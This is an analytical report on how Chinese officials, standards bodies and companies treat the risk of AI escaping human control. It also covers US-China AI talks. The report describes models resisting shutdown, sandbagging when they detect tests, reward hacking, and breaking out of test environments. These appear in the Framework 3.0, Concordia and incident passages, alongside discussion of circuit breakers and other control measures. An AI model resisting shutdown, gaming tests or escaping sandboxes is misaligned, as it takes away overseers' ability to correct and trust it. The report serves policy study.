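The Chinese terms are also ambiguous. 失控, "loss of control", can describe a runaway AI system or a riot. 可控, "controllable", is common in technology policy, and the phrase 自主可控 describes equipment that China can make and run without foreign suppliers. When an official promises "safe, reliable and controllable" AI, only the context shows whether the official means that people will control the AI, that the state will control the companies, or that China will not depend on American chips.

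### Xi and the Party leadership

On 30 May 2023 Xi chaired a meeting of the Party's National Security Commission. The Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* reports that the official summary called, in the same sentence, for "dedicated efforts to safeguard political security" and for better security governance of internet data and AI. "Political security" is the official term for protecting the Party's rule and the political system. The pairing fits the Interim Measures, which appeared six weeks later.

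That same day, AI researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Sam Altman, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The commission also told officials to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios". The phrase referred to China's national security as a whole, although it can sound like a reply to the statement. The official Beijing Youth Daily reported that the meeting had also called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, without specifying who should control it.

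In July 2024 the Central Committee, which leads the Party between its congresses, adopted a long decision on reform that mentions generative AI and AI safety in separate passages. The passage on governing the internet calls for better ways to develop and manage generative AI, alongside plans to manage news and online opinion together. The passage on public safety calls for a system to supervise AI safety, in a list that also covers food, medicines and biosecurity.

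The public safety passage suggests that the leaders see AI as a physical hazard as well as a source of unwelcome content, but it does not specify the hazard. The decision does not legally bind companies, but it commits officials to finishing its reforms by 2029. Ministries therefore have to set up some kind of AI supervision, though they can choose what to check.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's top seven leaders, was more explicit about the dangers of competition in a speech at Davos in 2025. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, he called unchecked international rivalry in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect. He also compared AI to driving on a highway, where a driver needs working brakes before accelerating with confidence.

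The clearest statement from China's top leadership is Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said AI should "always remain under human control", as quoted in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to support this, and said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control (失控).

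In this speech Xi was talking about humans controlling machines. One of the questions he asked the audience in the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), was "How to get along with thinking machines?" That question fits human control of machines better than it fits censorship.

Safety was the second of Xi's four proposals, after open-source AI and innovation. In the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), he followed the line about human control with a complaint about countries that stretch the idea of national security, presumably meaning the United States and its export controls. He also compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

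The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned about superintelligence, takes the speech as a sign that China wants to cooperate. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) summarises Xi as warning that AI could escape human control. That summary is fair, although Xi did not say how an escape might happen or how likely he thought it was. He also had a diplomatic reason to sound responsible, because he was speaking to foreign guests at a meeting where China was promoting its new World AI Cooperation Organization.

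Chinese officials often copy their leaders' phrases into policy documents, so the speech could still influence policy within China. Two months later, TC260 reused Xi's sentence about monitoring, early warning and human control almost word for word in a new version of its Framework.

### The first two versions of the Framework

TC260, the committee behind the safety tests for chatbots, published the first *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The framework lists risks and suggests countermeasures. It separates risks that come from the technology itself from those that come from its use, according to China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024). The risks it lists include an AI becoming autonomous and trying to seize control from humans.

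TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 a year later. Experts from universities, research laboratories and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it. The two versions describe loss of control in similar terms:

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
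|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Rapid progress in AI | A sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence |
| Resources | AI obtains outside resources by itself | Same |
| Copying | AI replicates itself | Same |
| Power | AI seeks power and competes with humans for control | AI seeks power |
| Governing principle | None specifically on loss of control | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
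| Main countermeasures | Emergency controls for AI in important sectors | Human control at critical stages, "circuit breakers and one-click control" |

An AI system might first get hold of money, accounts or rented computing power. It could then use these to copy itself to other machines and keep running after its developer had switched off the original. By the time it sought power over people or institutions, there might no longer be one company able to stop it. The 2024 version also mentions AI developing self-awareness, but a system could do all of this without it. Computer worms, for example, already copy themselves.

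The sudden leap described in version 2.0 would make the problem harder by removing the warning period. If models improve gradually, testers may see one that can almost copy itself and tighten security before a later model succeeds. After a sudden leap, the first model to show the ability might already be good enough to use it.

TC260 suggested circuit breakers and one-click controls for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker presumably stops a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, and a one-click control lets a person stop it by hand. These measures address only part of the scenario, because operators would have to use them before the system replicated itself, and they might have little time to do so after a sudden leap.

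An appendix to version 2.0 sets out principles for trustworthy AI. The first is that humans should "retain the final decision-making authority", and developers are to ensure this by building in a system of human control at critical stages. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that TC260 also called for international agreement on handling loss-of-control risks.

Chinese experts treated these additions as important. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 brought existential risks into policy discussions. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website, according to China Daily. Wang wrote that the Framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. In Chinese official language,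 "social stability" usually includes preventing protests, so Wang's list covers political control as well as human control of AI.

### Version 3.0 and models that disobey

TC260 released version 3.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* on 14 September 2026. In the preface, the committee warned that AI was beginning to improve itself and that progress might exceed people's ability to predict and control it. The framework also lists disobedient behaviour among the safety risks of today's models, whereas the 2024 text presented loss of control as a possible future risk.

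The examples come from industry reports. Some models, when ordered to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. The committee also described models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee did not name the models, but the description matches a July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

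TC260 concluded from these cases that if a model can interfere with the shutdown process, the operator cannot assume that a stop button will work, and that if it can recognise a test, a good result may be little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Both problems weaken the controls suggested in version 2.0. They also weaken any plan to let companies continue until officials see danger, because the officials would be relying on the tests.

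TC260's principles now include preventing agents from acting out of control and keeping AI "always" under human control. Another is to act promptly on risks to the public, national security and human survival. But TC260 also called promoting AI innovation the "top priority" and said regulators should leave companies room to make and correct mistakes. Leaving that room is hard to reconcile with the risk of a sudden escape, since a developer might get only one chance to prevent it.

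No version of the Framework is law. Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster that version 3.0 is guidance, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen also says that following it could win companies users' trust. A company that ignored the advice on human control would therefore risk annoying its regulator, even if it broke no specific rule.

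Some of the advice may become binding later. Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, point out that TC260 published a draft plan for detailed standards only four months after version 1.0. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its Framework into binding rules much faster than the United States would with its own voluntary framework.

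The standards from that plan that had already taken effect when the paper was written covered labels on AI-generated content. Labels are easier to regulate because an inspector can see whether an image has one. Nobody has an equally simple test for whether an AI system would resist shutdown under pressure, and such a test would be much harder to make a legal requirement.

Sheehan and Singer think the Framework's main audience is domestic. They note that TC260 released version 2.0 during China's cybersecurity week instead of at the United Nations the following week, and that the Framework had already led to Chinese standards. TC260 chose the same domestic event for version 3.0. The Framework could still be mostly meant to impress foreign audiences, since TC260 published official English translations and the first version was meant to support China's international AI initiative.

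Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has been in no hurry to issue more binding laws since its generative AI rules, and uses TC260's annual updates to keep its influence. An agency competing with other ministries has reason to claim responsibility for a new category of danger. A longer section on loss of control is therefore imperfect evidence that China's leaders are alarmed, though this doesn't make the danger less real.

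### The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents

The CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry addressed loss of control more practically in their joint guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines require developers to improve their ability to discover improper behaviour by an agent, intervene, block it and recover from it.

If a company tells an agent to remove duplicate entries from its customer database and the agent starts deleting entries that aren't duplicates, the developer's software should detect the unusual deletions and let someone pause the agent. The software should then be able to withdraw the agent's access to the database, and a backup should restore the lost records. These ordinary engineering precautions would be useful whether the cause was a software bug, a hacker or an AI pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

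The agencies list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. The phrase probably refers to an agent that misbehaves during a task, which is much narrower than the Framework's scenario of an AI competing with humanity for power. The narrower problem is still a good place to start, because a developer who cannot stop an agent from deleting records is unlikely to stop a more capable one from copying itself.

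The agencies also want users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. This could mean approving every important action beforehand or being able to cancel it afterwards. Cancelling does little good if the agent has already sent money abroad or published a secret. Approving actions beforehand would be safer, but people who have to approve many actions a day soon stop reading them.

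The guidelines have more official backing than the Framework because three agencies issued them. But they are "opinions", which Chinese agencies generally use to set policy rather than to create offences with penalties. The Straits Times mentions no deadline, pass mark or fine. A regulator would probably have to use another law to punish a developer, or raise the problem informally.

TC260's 90-page report on agents lists 11 security threats across an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Most are near-term problems, such as data leaks and agents using tools without permission. The committee also recommended limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which, according to the newsletter, suggest "some concern about loss of human control".

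### The state security minister's essay

Chen Yixin published his essay on 13 September 2026, one day before TC260 released version 3.0. His ministry's concerns differ from the committee's. This is how the Chinese financial site 金融界 reports his six risks:

| Risk, in Chen's order | Chen's concerns |
|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces using deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict |
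| Cyberattacks | AI that finds software flaws, links them into an attack and makes hacking cheaper |
| Spying and leaks | Foreign spies collecting data, and Chinese users entering sensitive information into foreign AI products |
| Unequal technological development | Foreign export controls, blacklists and closed models |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility for automated decisions |
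| Warfare | AI for intelligence, decisions and targeting |

Chen put political security first, noting as background that AI had more than 500 million users in China by June 2026. He worried that opponents could use AI to produce propaganda cheaply and in bulk, threatening what he called China's political, institutional and ideological security. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes the danger as one to the "security of the country's political regime". In this scenario, the danger to the Party comes from opponents using AI that does exactly what they want.

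He gave a similar warning about American models, naming Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that cyber conflict had entered a new stage, in which AI systems attack and defend against each other. He feared that some countries and organisations could quickly find large numbers of flaws in China's critical infrastructure. TC260's version 3.0 also covers this danger and adds that agents working towards a legitimate goal might decide on their own to attack a system.

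Chen did not mention Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, according to The Straits Times. Chen did criticise open-source agent tools such as one nicknamed "Lobster", but the concern was again about hackers, who might use the tools to take over a user's device.

None of Chen's six risks is about losing control of AI. The closest is social governance, where he mentioned opaque algorithms and the difficulty of assigning responsibility for automated decisions. A minister of state security would naturally write most about spies and hostile propaganda, so the essay is better evidence of his ministry's priorities than of the whole leadership's.

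Chen also supported rapid development. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), the essay opens with Xi's guidance on AI, which treats innovation as the main driving force and security as a basic requirement. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen called for the swift creation of a system to prevent and control AI risks, but that system is meant to help the industry develop in an orderly way. At about the same time, China dismissed American calls for a slowdown.

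### How high a priority is it?

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked loss of control against other AI risks in a November 2025 report on AI safety. According to AI Safety in China, the report graded risks by how severe they would be, how likely they are and how mature the technology is.

CAICT gave AGI-related self-awareness and loss of control a "medium-low" priority. It considered the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology still immature. It rated data leaks from chatbots in some industries higher, at medium, because they are likely, though each does less harm. The think tank still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

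The ranking depends on how one weighs a small chance of disaster. Suppose a data leak has a 50% chance of causing 10 units of harm, while loss of control has a 1% chance of causing 10,000. The expected harm is 5 units for the leak and 100 for loss of control, so loss of control should rank first. CAICT did not publish such a calculation, and nobody knows the true numbers. But its grading shows that a government can accept that an AI disaster would be terrible and still give it little attention.

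CAICT's grading of the risk may also be out of date, because it predates the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and TC260's listing of resistance to shutdown as a present concern. Under CAICT's own method, more evidence that models can evade control should raise the risk's likelihood and therefore its priority.

Judging by its testing, CAICT considered the risks from coding models more urgent. It examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high. In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT also found that Chinese safety tests concentrate on whether models follow domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests pay more attention to frontier risks. China may therefore have less experience testing for the dangers that TC260 describes.

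Sheehan and Singer see growing concern in the successive texts, and the changes between 2024 and 2026 support them. TC260 first described loss of control as a possible future scenario, then addressed it in a governing principle, and later cited reported cases of models disobeying people. The concern also reached the top leadership. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, warned of threats to human survival, but official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI. Eight months later Xi himself called for measures against loss of control.

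Critics such as Lee think that when officials talk about controlling AI, they still mostly mean controlling information. Sheehan and Singer agree about the binding rules, and the 2025 chatbot standard dropped its predecessor's passage on loss of control. But information control cannot explain why TC260 wrote about models disabling shutdown scripts, which a model can do without producing any forbidden text.

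Other critics doubt China's sincerity in talks with foreigners. Melanie Hart, a China specialist, said Beijing had used earlier AI safety meetings with the Biden administration mainly to gather information about the United States. Beijing often sent foreign ministry officials without technical expertise, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). Her criticism is a reason to discount diplomatic speeches, including Xi's in Shanghai, but it applies less to long technical documents that Chinese companies and regulators are supposed to use.

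The documents are good evidence that Chinese officials understand the danger of AI escaping human control, and that the idea has spread from technical experts to the top leadership. They are much weaker evidence that officials would accept slower progress to avoid that danger. The texts that describe the danger in most detail are voluntary, while the Interim Measures, which companies must obey, do not mention it.

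Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI technologies, including development inside a laboratory. Zhou cites scientists' warnings about superintelligence and wants strict conditions to prevent abuse of the power. But Zhou wants to add it only after China passes a general AI law, and acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs one now.

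## What China does about human-level AI and superintelligence

The Chinese government gives up little by issuing official warnings about AI, so its economic plans and its treatment of companies that want to build superintelligence are better evidence of how much progress it would sacrifice to keep AI under human control.

### The Five-Year Plan's phrase about AGI

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, sets national priorities until 2030 and shapes ministries' budgets and rules. It calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", in the translation used by *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. According to the newsletter, AGI had not appeared in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023.

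Translators disagree about the Chinese term, 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and 通用 means "general" or "for general use". Johanna Costigan, who co-edited DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan, translates the term as "general-purpose AI", meaning AI with many uses. American definitions of AGI, by contrast, usually concern how closely a system matches human intelligence. A chatbot that can draft a contract and suggest a recipe is general-purpose, even if it cannot do the job of a lawyer or a chef.

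"AGI" seems the better translation here, although the planners may not have had a precise level of ability in mind. Costigan's reading is natural, because the plan also calls for developing "general-purpose large models and industry-specific models" in parallel, and there "general-purpose" plainly means "not tied to one industry". But that passage already covers general-purpose models, so the disputed phrase would add little if it meant the same thing. China also has no need to explore pathways to general-purpose models, since Alibaba already sells them.

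"Exploring" is a weak verb compared with "accelerate", which the document uses in many of its other instructions to officials. Concordia, in its newsletter, interprets "exploring" as implying neither a near date nor confidence in any one technical route. Costigan points out that the government's 2026 work report, which sets tasks for a single year, does not mention AGI, and she concludes that officials see it as a longer-term goal.

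Most of the plan's content on AI is about using it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another contributor to the forum, counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. Concordia counts 30, presumably by a different method. The plan calls for better chips, computing centres and data, and for AI to be used in everything from factories to scientific research. At the meetings where the plan appeared, the head of the NDRC cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan of output by 2030, but officials have no comparable figure for progress towards AGI.

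### Is AGI central to Beijing's strategy?

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, written before the plan appeared, argues that AGI research and the spread of AI through the economy are parts of one strategy, and that observers who call China's AI policy "application-first" have misread it. In this view, everyday AI brings in money and public support, while frontier research gives China technology that foreigners cannot withhold.

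The foundation's best evidence is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose creation in 2020 was backed by the city government and the science ministry. The institute's task is to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities, which is AGI in the ordinary English sense. In 2023 the city also promised to support "exploring new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems. National planners used nearly the same words three years later.

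Some of the other evidence has the same translation problem. The foundation cites a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" in Inner Mongolia, which drew more than 120 companies, and a similar one in Anhui with more than 300 project teams. The word "application" suggests many contestants were finding uses for existing models. The foundation also quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "win the advantage" in AI, but he was speaking about AI as a whole.

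Most of the DigiChina forum's contributors who discuss AI emphasise its uses. Costigan thinks officials have used policies and slogans to tell companies to concentrate on existing AI. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes a computing policy designed to make fuller use of the chips China already has, by pooling data centres and moving organisations onto shared cloud services.

However, that policy doesn't make clear whether the government wants AGI, because a government that cannot buy enough advanced chips might promote efficiency and applications either way. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes that the plan also considers building "ultra-large" computing clusters, which a developer could use to train frontier models.

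The evidence fits a government that funds AGI research as one of several bets but expects most of its officials to deliver applications. The Jamestown Foundation argues that Beijing is pursuing AGI, while Costigan argues that Beijing has not made AGI a priority because it is distant and uncertain. Neither account describes a government avoiding AGI out of fear, so the argument that the Party will hold back from superintelligence depends little on which is right.

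### What companies say they want

In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and said the "ultimate goal" was artificial superintelligence, as the Jamestown Foundation reports. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI. The investment firm Shanda recruited a Tsinghua University professor to build an AGI company that would compete with DeepSeek. Z.ai has said it wants its next model to train itself.

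Executives have reason to exaggerate, since a grand goal attracts investors and engineers. But Alibaba had been fined during the crackdown on technology firms, so Wu is unlikely to have announced a goal that he expected to anger the Party.

No official objection appears in the accounts of Wu's speech and Liang's ambitions. This is weak evidence that officials did not object, because they often give companies guidance in private. The state's public actions look more like support. State investors put money into DeepSeek in 2026, long after Liang had made his aims known, and officials let the company register its models for release abroad.

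The Five-Year Plan also gives companies some freedom to choose their own research. Ben Murphy of CSET, writing in the DigiChina forum, notes that it promises leading companies "greater autonomy" over technical approaches in state-funded projects. Charles Sun of Yale adds that the state is not telling companies which models to build. It does make some choices cheaper, for example through a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. A company seeking superintelligence on Chinese chips could benefit from such policies as easily as one making translation software.

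### Rules and the training of powerful models

None of China's main AI rules guards against loss of human control by limiting how capable a model a company may train. The Interim Measures exempt internal development, and the 2025 chatbot standard mainly tests the content of a model's output. The export controls proposed in October do not limit training either, although ministries gave AI escaping control as one reason for them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026).

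The Five-Year Plan promises risk management over the "full AI lifecycle", with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. That lifecycle includes training, so future rules under this heading could cover work inside laboratories. The plan gives few details, and its only concrete examples of risks, according to AI Safety in China, are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

The plan also endorses what the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, in the DigiChina forum, calls "trigger-based regulation". Regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once a concrete problem appears. This works fairly well for deepfake fraud, because officials can tighten the rules after the first cases to protect others. It would work badly for a model that copies itself to computers abroad, because the first clear case might be impossible to reverse.

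### Safety institutions and promises

In February 2025, around the time of an international AI summit in Paris, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and gives foreign safety researchers a recognised group to talk to. It is not a regulator and cannot order a company to hand over a model or stop a training run.

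Two months earlier, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and research frontier safety. Breaking these promises would mainly damage a company's reputation.

Z.ai had already made a firmer promise in May 2024, when it joined OpenAI, Google and others in signing commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to define unacceptable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below those levels. The 17 companies' commitments did not include a promise to stop at any level of risk.

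In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed a voluntary framework with "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment. It covers dangers such as self-replication, deception and AI research that runs without human control.

| Body or promise | What it does | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Connects Chinese experts with each other and with foreign institutes | None |
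| Commitments by 17 companies | Promises of testing, safety teams, openness and research | Each company polices itself |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework | Proposes levels of danger at which development should stop | None |
| CAC filing system | Checks chatbots, mainly for banned content | Can keep a chatbot from the public, but does not cover internal training |

Some developers have recently taken their own precautions. In September and October, briefings from AI Safety in China (2026) covered Z.ai's staged release of its GLM-5.3 model, a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi, and DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. These are sensible steps, and a commercial company would have reason to take most of them without pressure from the Party, for example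 because customers do not want an agent that cheats.

### Concordia's tests

Concordia also tests models itself, through a platform that gives each a "risk index" in several areas. An earlier set of results, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, appears to come from this platform and shows how much the highest index in each area rose over a year.

| Area | Rise in the highest risk index |
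|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyber offence | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas. The cyber offence indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell. The 50% figure follows the worst score in each area, so a single risky model could account for the whole increase. It does not mean that a disaster had become 50% more likely.

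The 2026 updates were more worrying. In May, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Progress on misuse does not automatically help prevent loss of control, because a model trained to refuse a request for a poison recipe might still deceive the people testing it.

In July Concordia launched a second version of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In its August update, Concordia said risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the platform might explain some of that rise, so the August results are hard to compare with earlier ones. Britain's AI Security Institute reported the same month that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around a test environment.

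Chinese officials can read these results, and Concordia presented its platform at a conference that Xi attended. But no Chinese rule requires a regulator to act or the developer to pause when a model's index crosses a threshold.

### The call to slow down

China responded quickly to Dario Amodei's call for slower frontier AI development. Rao reported that by 14 September 2026 Beijing had dismissed American calls to slow down.

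Anthropic was a poor messenger because it had accused Chinese developers that month of misusing its models. Suspicion of American motives predated that accusation. A Chinese state media article had accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, according to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that each country saw the other as the problem.

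President Trump then made it easier for China to refuse. On the day he met Xi at the White House, he said both countries wanted to leave AI as it was, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But the Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs. Both accounts can be true if the safeguards Xi wanted did not include slower development. That would fit his government's response to Anthropic.

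The Party's leaders may still be cautious about AI. The refusal shows only that they were not cautious enough to welcome a pause that would have left the Americans ahead.

### Talks with the United States

The American and Chinese governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Carnegie judges that the meeting made no meaningful progress.

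AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) gives the talks a little more credit, attributing to them the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China has therefore accepted one limit on AI, but it was narrow, placed no burden on Chinese companies, and is one that neither side can easily verify.

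Direct talks then stopped for two years. The 2026 talks have gone as follows:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start an AI dialogue |
| 20 September | Economic officials discuss a channel for AI incidents in New York |
| 26 September | Both governments announce the dialogue and the channel |
| 10 November | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sets out the American agenda |
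| 19 November | Trump and Xi discuss AI again in Shenzhen |

Bessent has led the US side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Both are economic officials. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that MOFCOM called the New York meeting the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations.

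The arrangement gives the talks powerful sponsors, but it also puts AI safety alongside tariffs and farm exports, so either side could trade it for something else. Carnegie discusses one such bargain, "chips for safety", in which the United States would loosen its chip controls and China would make stronger safety commitments. But the negotiators kept chip controls out of the September discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

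### What the two sides agreed

The White House account of September's agreement (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and the Chinese account (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*) match on the main points. The two governments will hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither account mentions a limit on what companies may build.

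The White House's name for the dialogue, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. The dialogue could cover only today's chatbots and agents. The White House says both sides agreed to use the term, but Xinhua's report refers only to AI. China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). China's agreement to take part therefore does not show that its leaders expect a system far more capable than humans.

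Bessent wants the talks to cover more than that. In New York on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to compare how they check advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of important decisions. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reported that he planned to discuss superintelligence with Chinese officials in Shenzhen. The Chinese summary of September's agreement lists neither pre-release checks nor human control over decisions, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out, so the American side may be setting most of the agenda.

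The incident channel is the most practical result so far. If an AI agent escaped from a test at a laboratory in Hangzhou and got into the network of an American electricity company, the company would see an intrusion from China and might reasonably suspect the Chinese military. A quick message through the channel explaining what had happened could stop the American government from retaliating, and might help engineers shut the agent down.

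OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. It found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether the US government should have to report a similar incident to Beijing, because neither side has said what counts as a serious incident or who would answer the call. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

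The channel also depends on a government knowing about an accident in its own country. The Chinese authorities would rely on a laboratory to tell them it had lost control of a model, but the Interim Measures do not require laboratories to report problems that arise in internal research.

After the meeting in Shenzhen, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement but cites only Trump. Trump also said that day that he would not allow strong rules to suppress superintelligence. Xi's opening remarks, as reported in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), were about US-China relations in general.

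The governments had not announced a date for November's round of the dialogue by the 17th, and it is unclear whether the round took place separately from the summit. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

### How this compares with a cautious Party

The table compares China's conduct with what one would expect of a Party determined not to build AI it could not control.

| Subject | What China has done | Does it suggest a cautious Party? |
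|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Regulated content, data and exports, but not the training of very capable models | No |
| Self-improving AI | Let companies pursue it openly | No |
| Interventions | Acted over foreign ownership, leaks and banned content | No |
| Public money | Funded AGI research, but put more emphasis on applications | Unclear |
| Diplomacy | Agreed to talks and an incident channel, with no limit on capability | Slightly |
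| Serious accidents | Added models that resist shutdown to official guidance | Slightly |

The first three answers matter most because they concern things the Chinese state can do without American agreement, such as making laboratories report dangerous test results or requiring permission for research on AI that improves itself. It has shown with Manus that it will upset founders and investors when it cares enough about the outcome.

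Diplomacy is harder to interpret, because an incident channel would be useful both to a government that feared losing control of AI and to one that mainly feared an accidental conflict. Accidents so far are also weak evidence of how Chinese officials would respond to a loss of control. The best-known escape involved OpenAI's agents, over which Chinese officials had no power. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a Chinese model, but its behaviour in a British test harmed nobody, and people around the world had already downloaded the weights.

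If the Party is waiting to act until the danger is closer, its most likely preparation is the monitoring and early-warning system promised in the Five-Year Plan. Whether that system would help prevent a loss of control depends largely on whether officials build it to detect models that evade their developers, or only the deepfakes and data abuse that the plan names.
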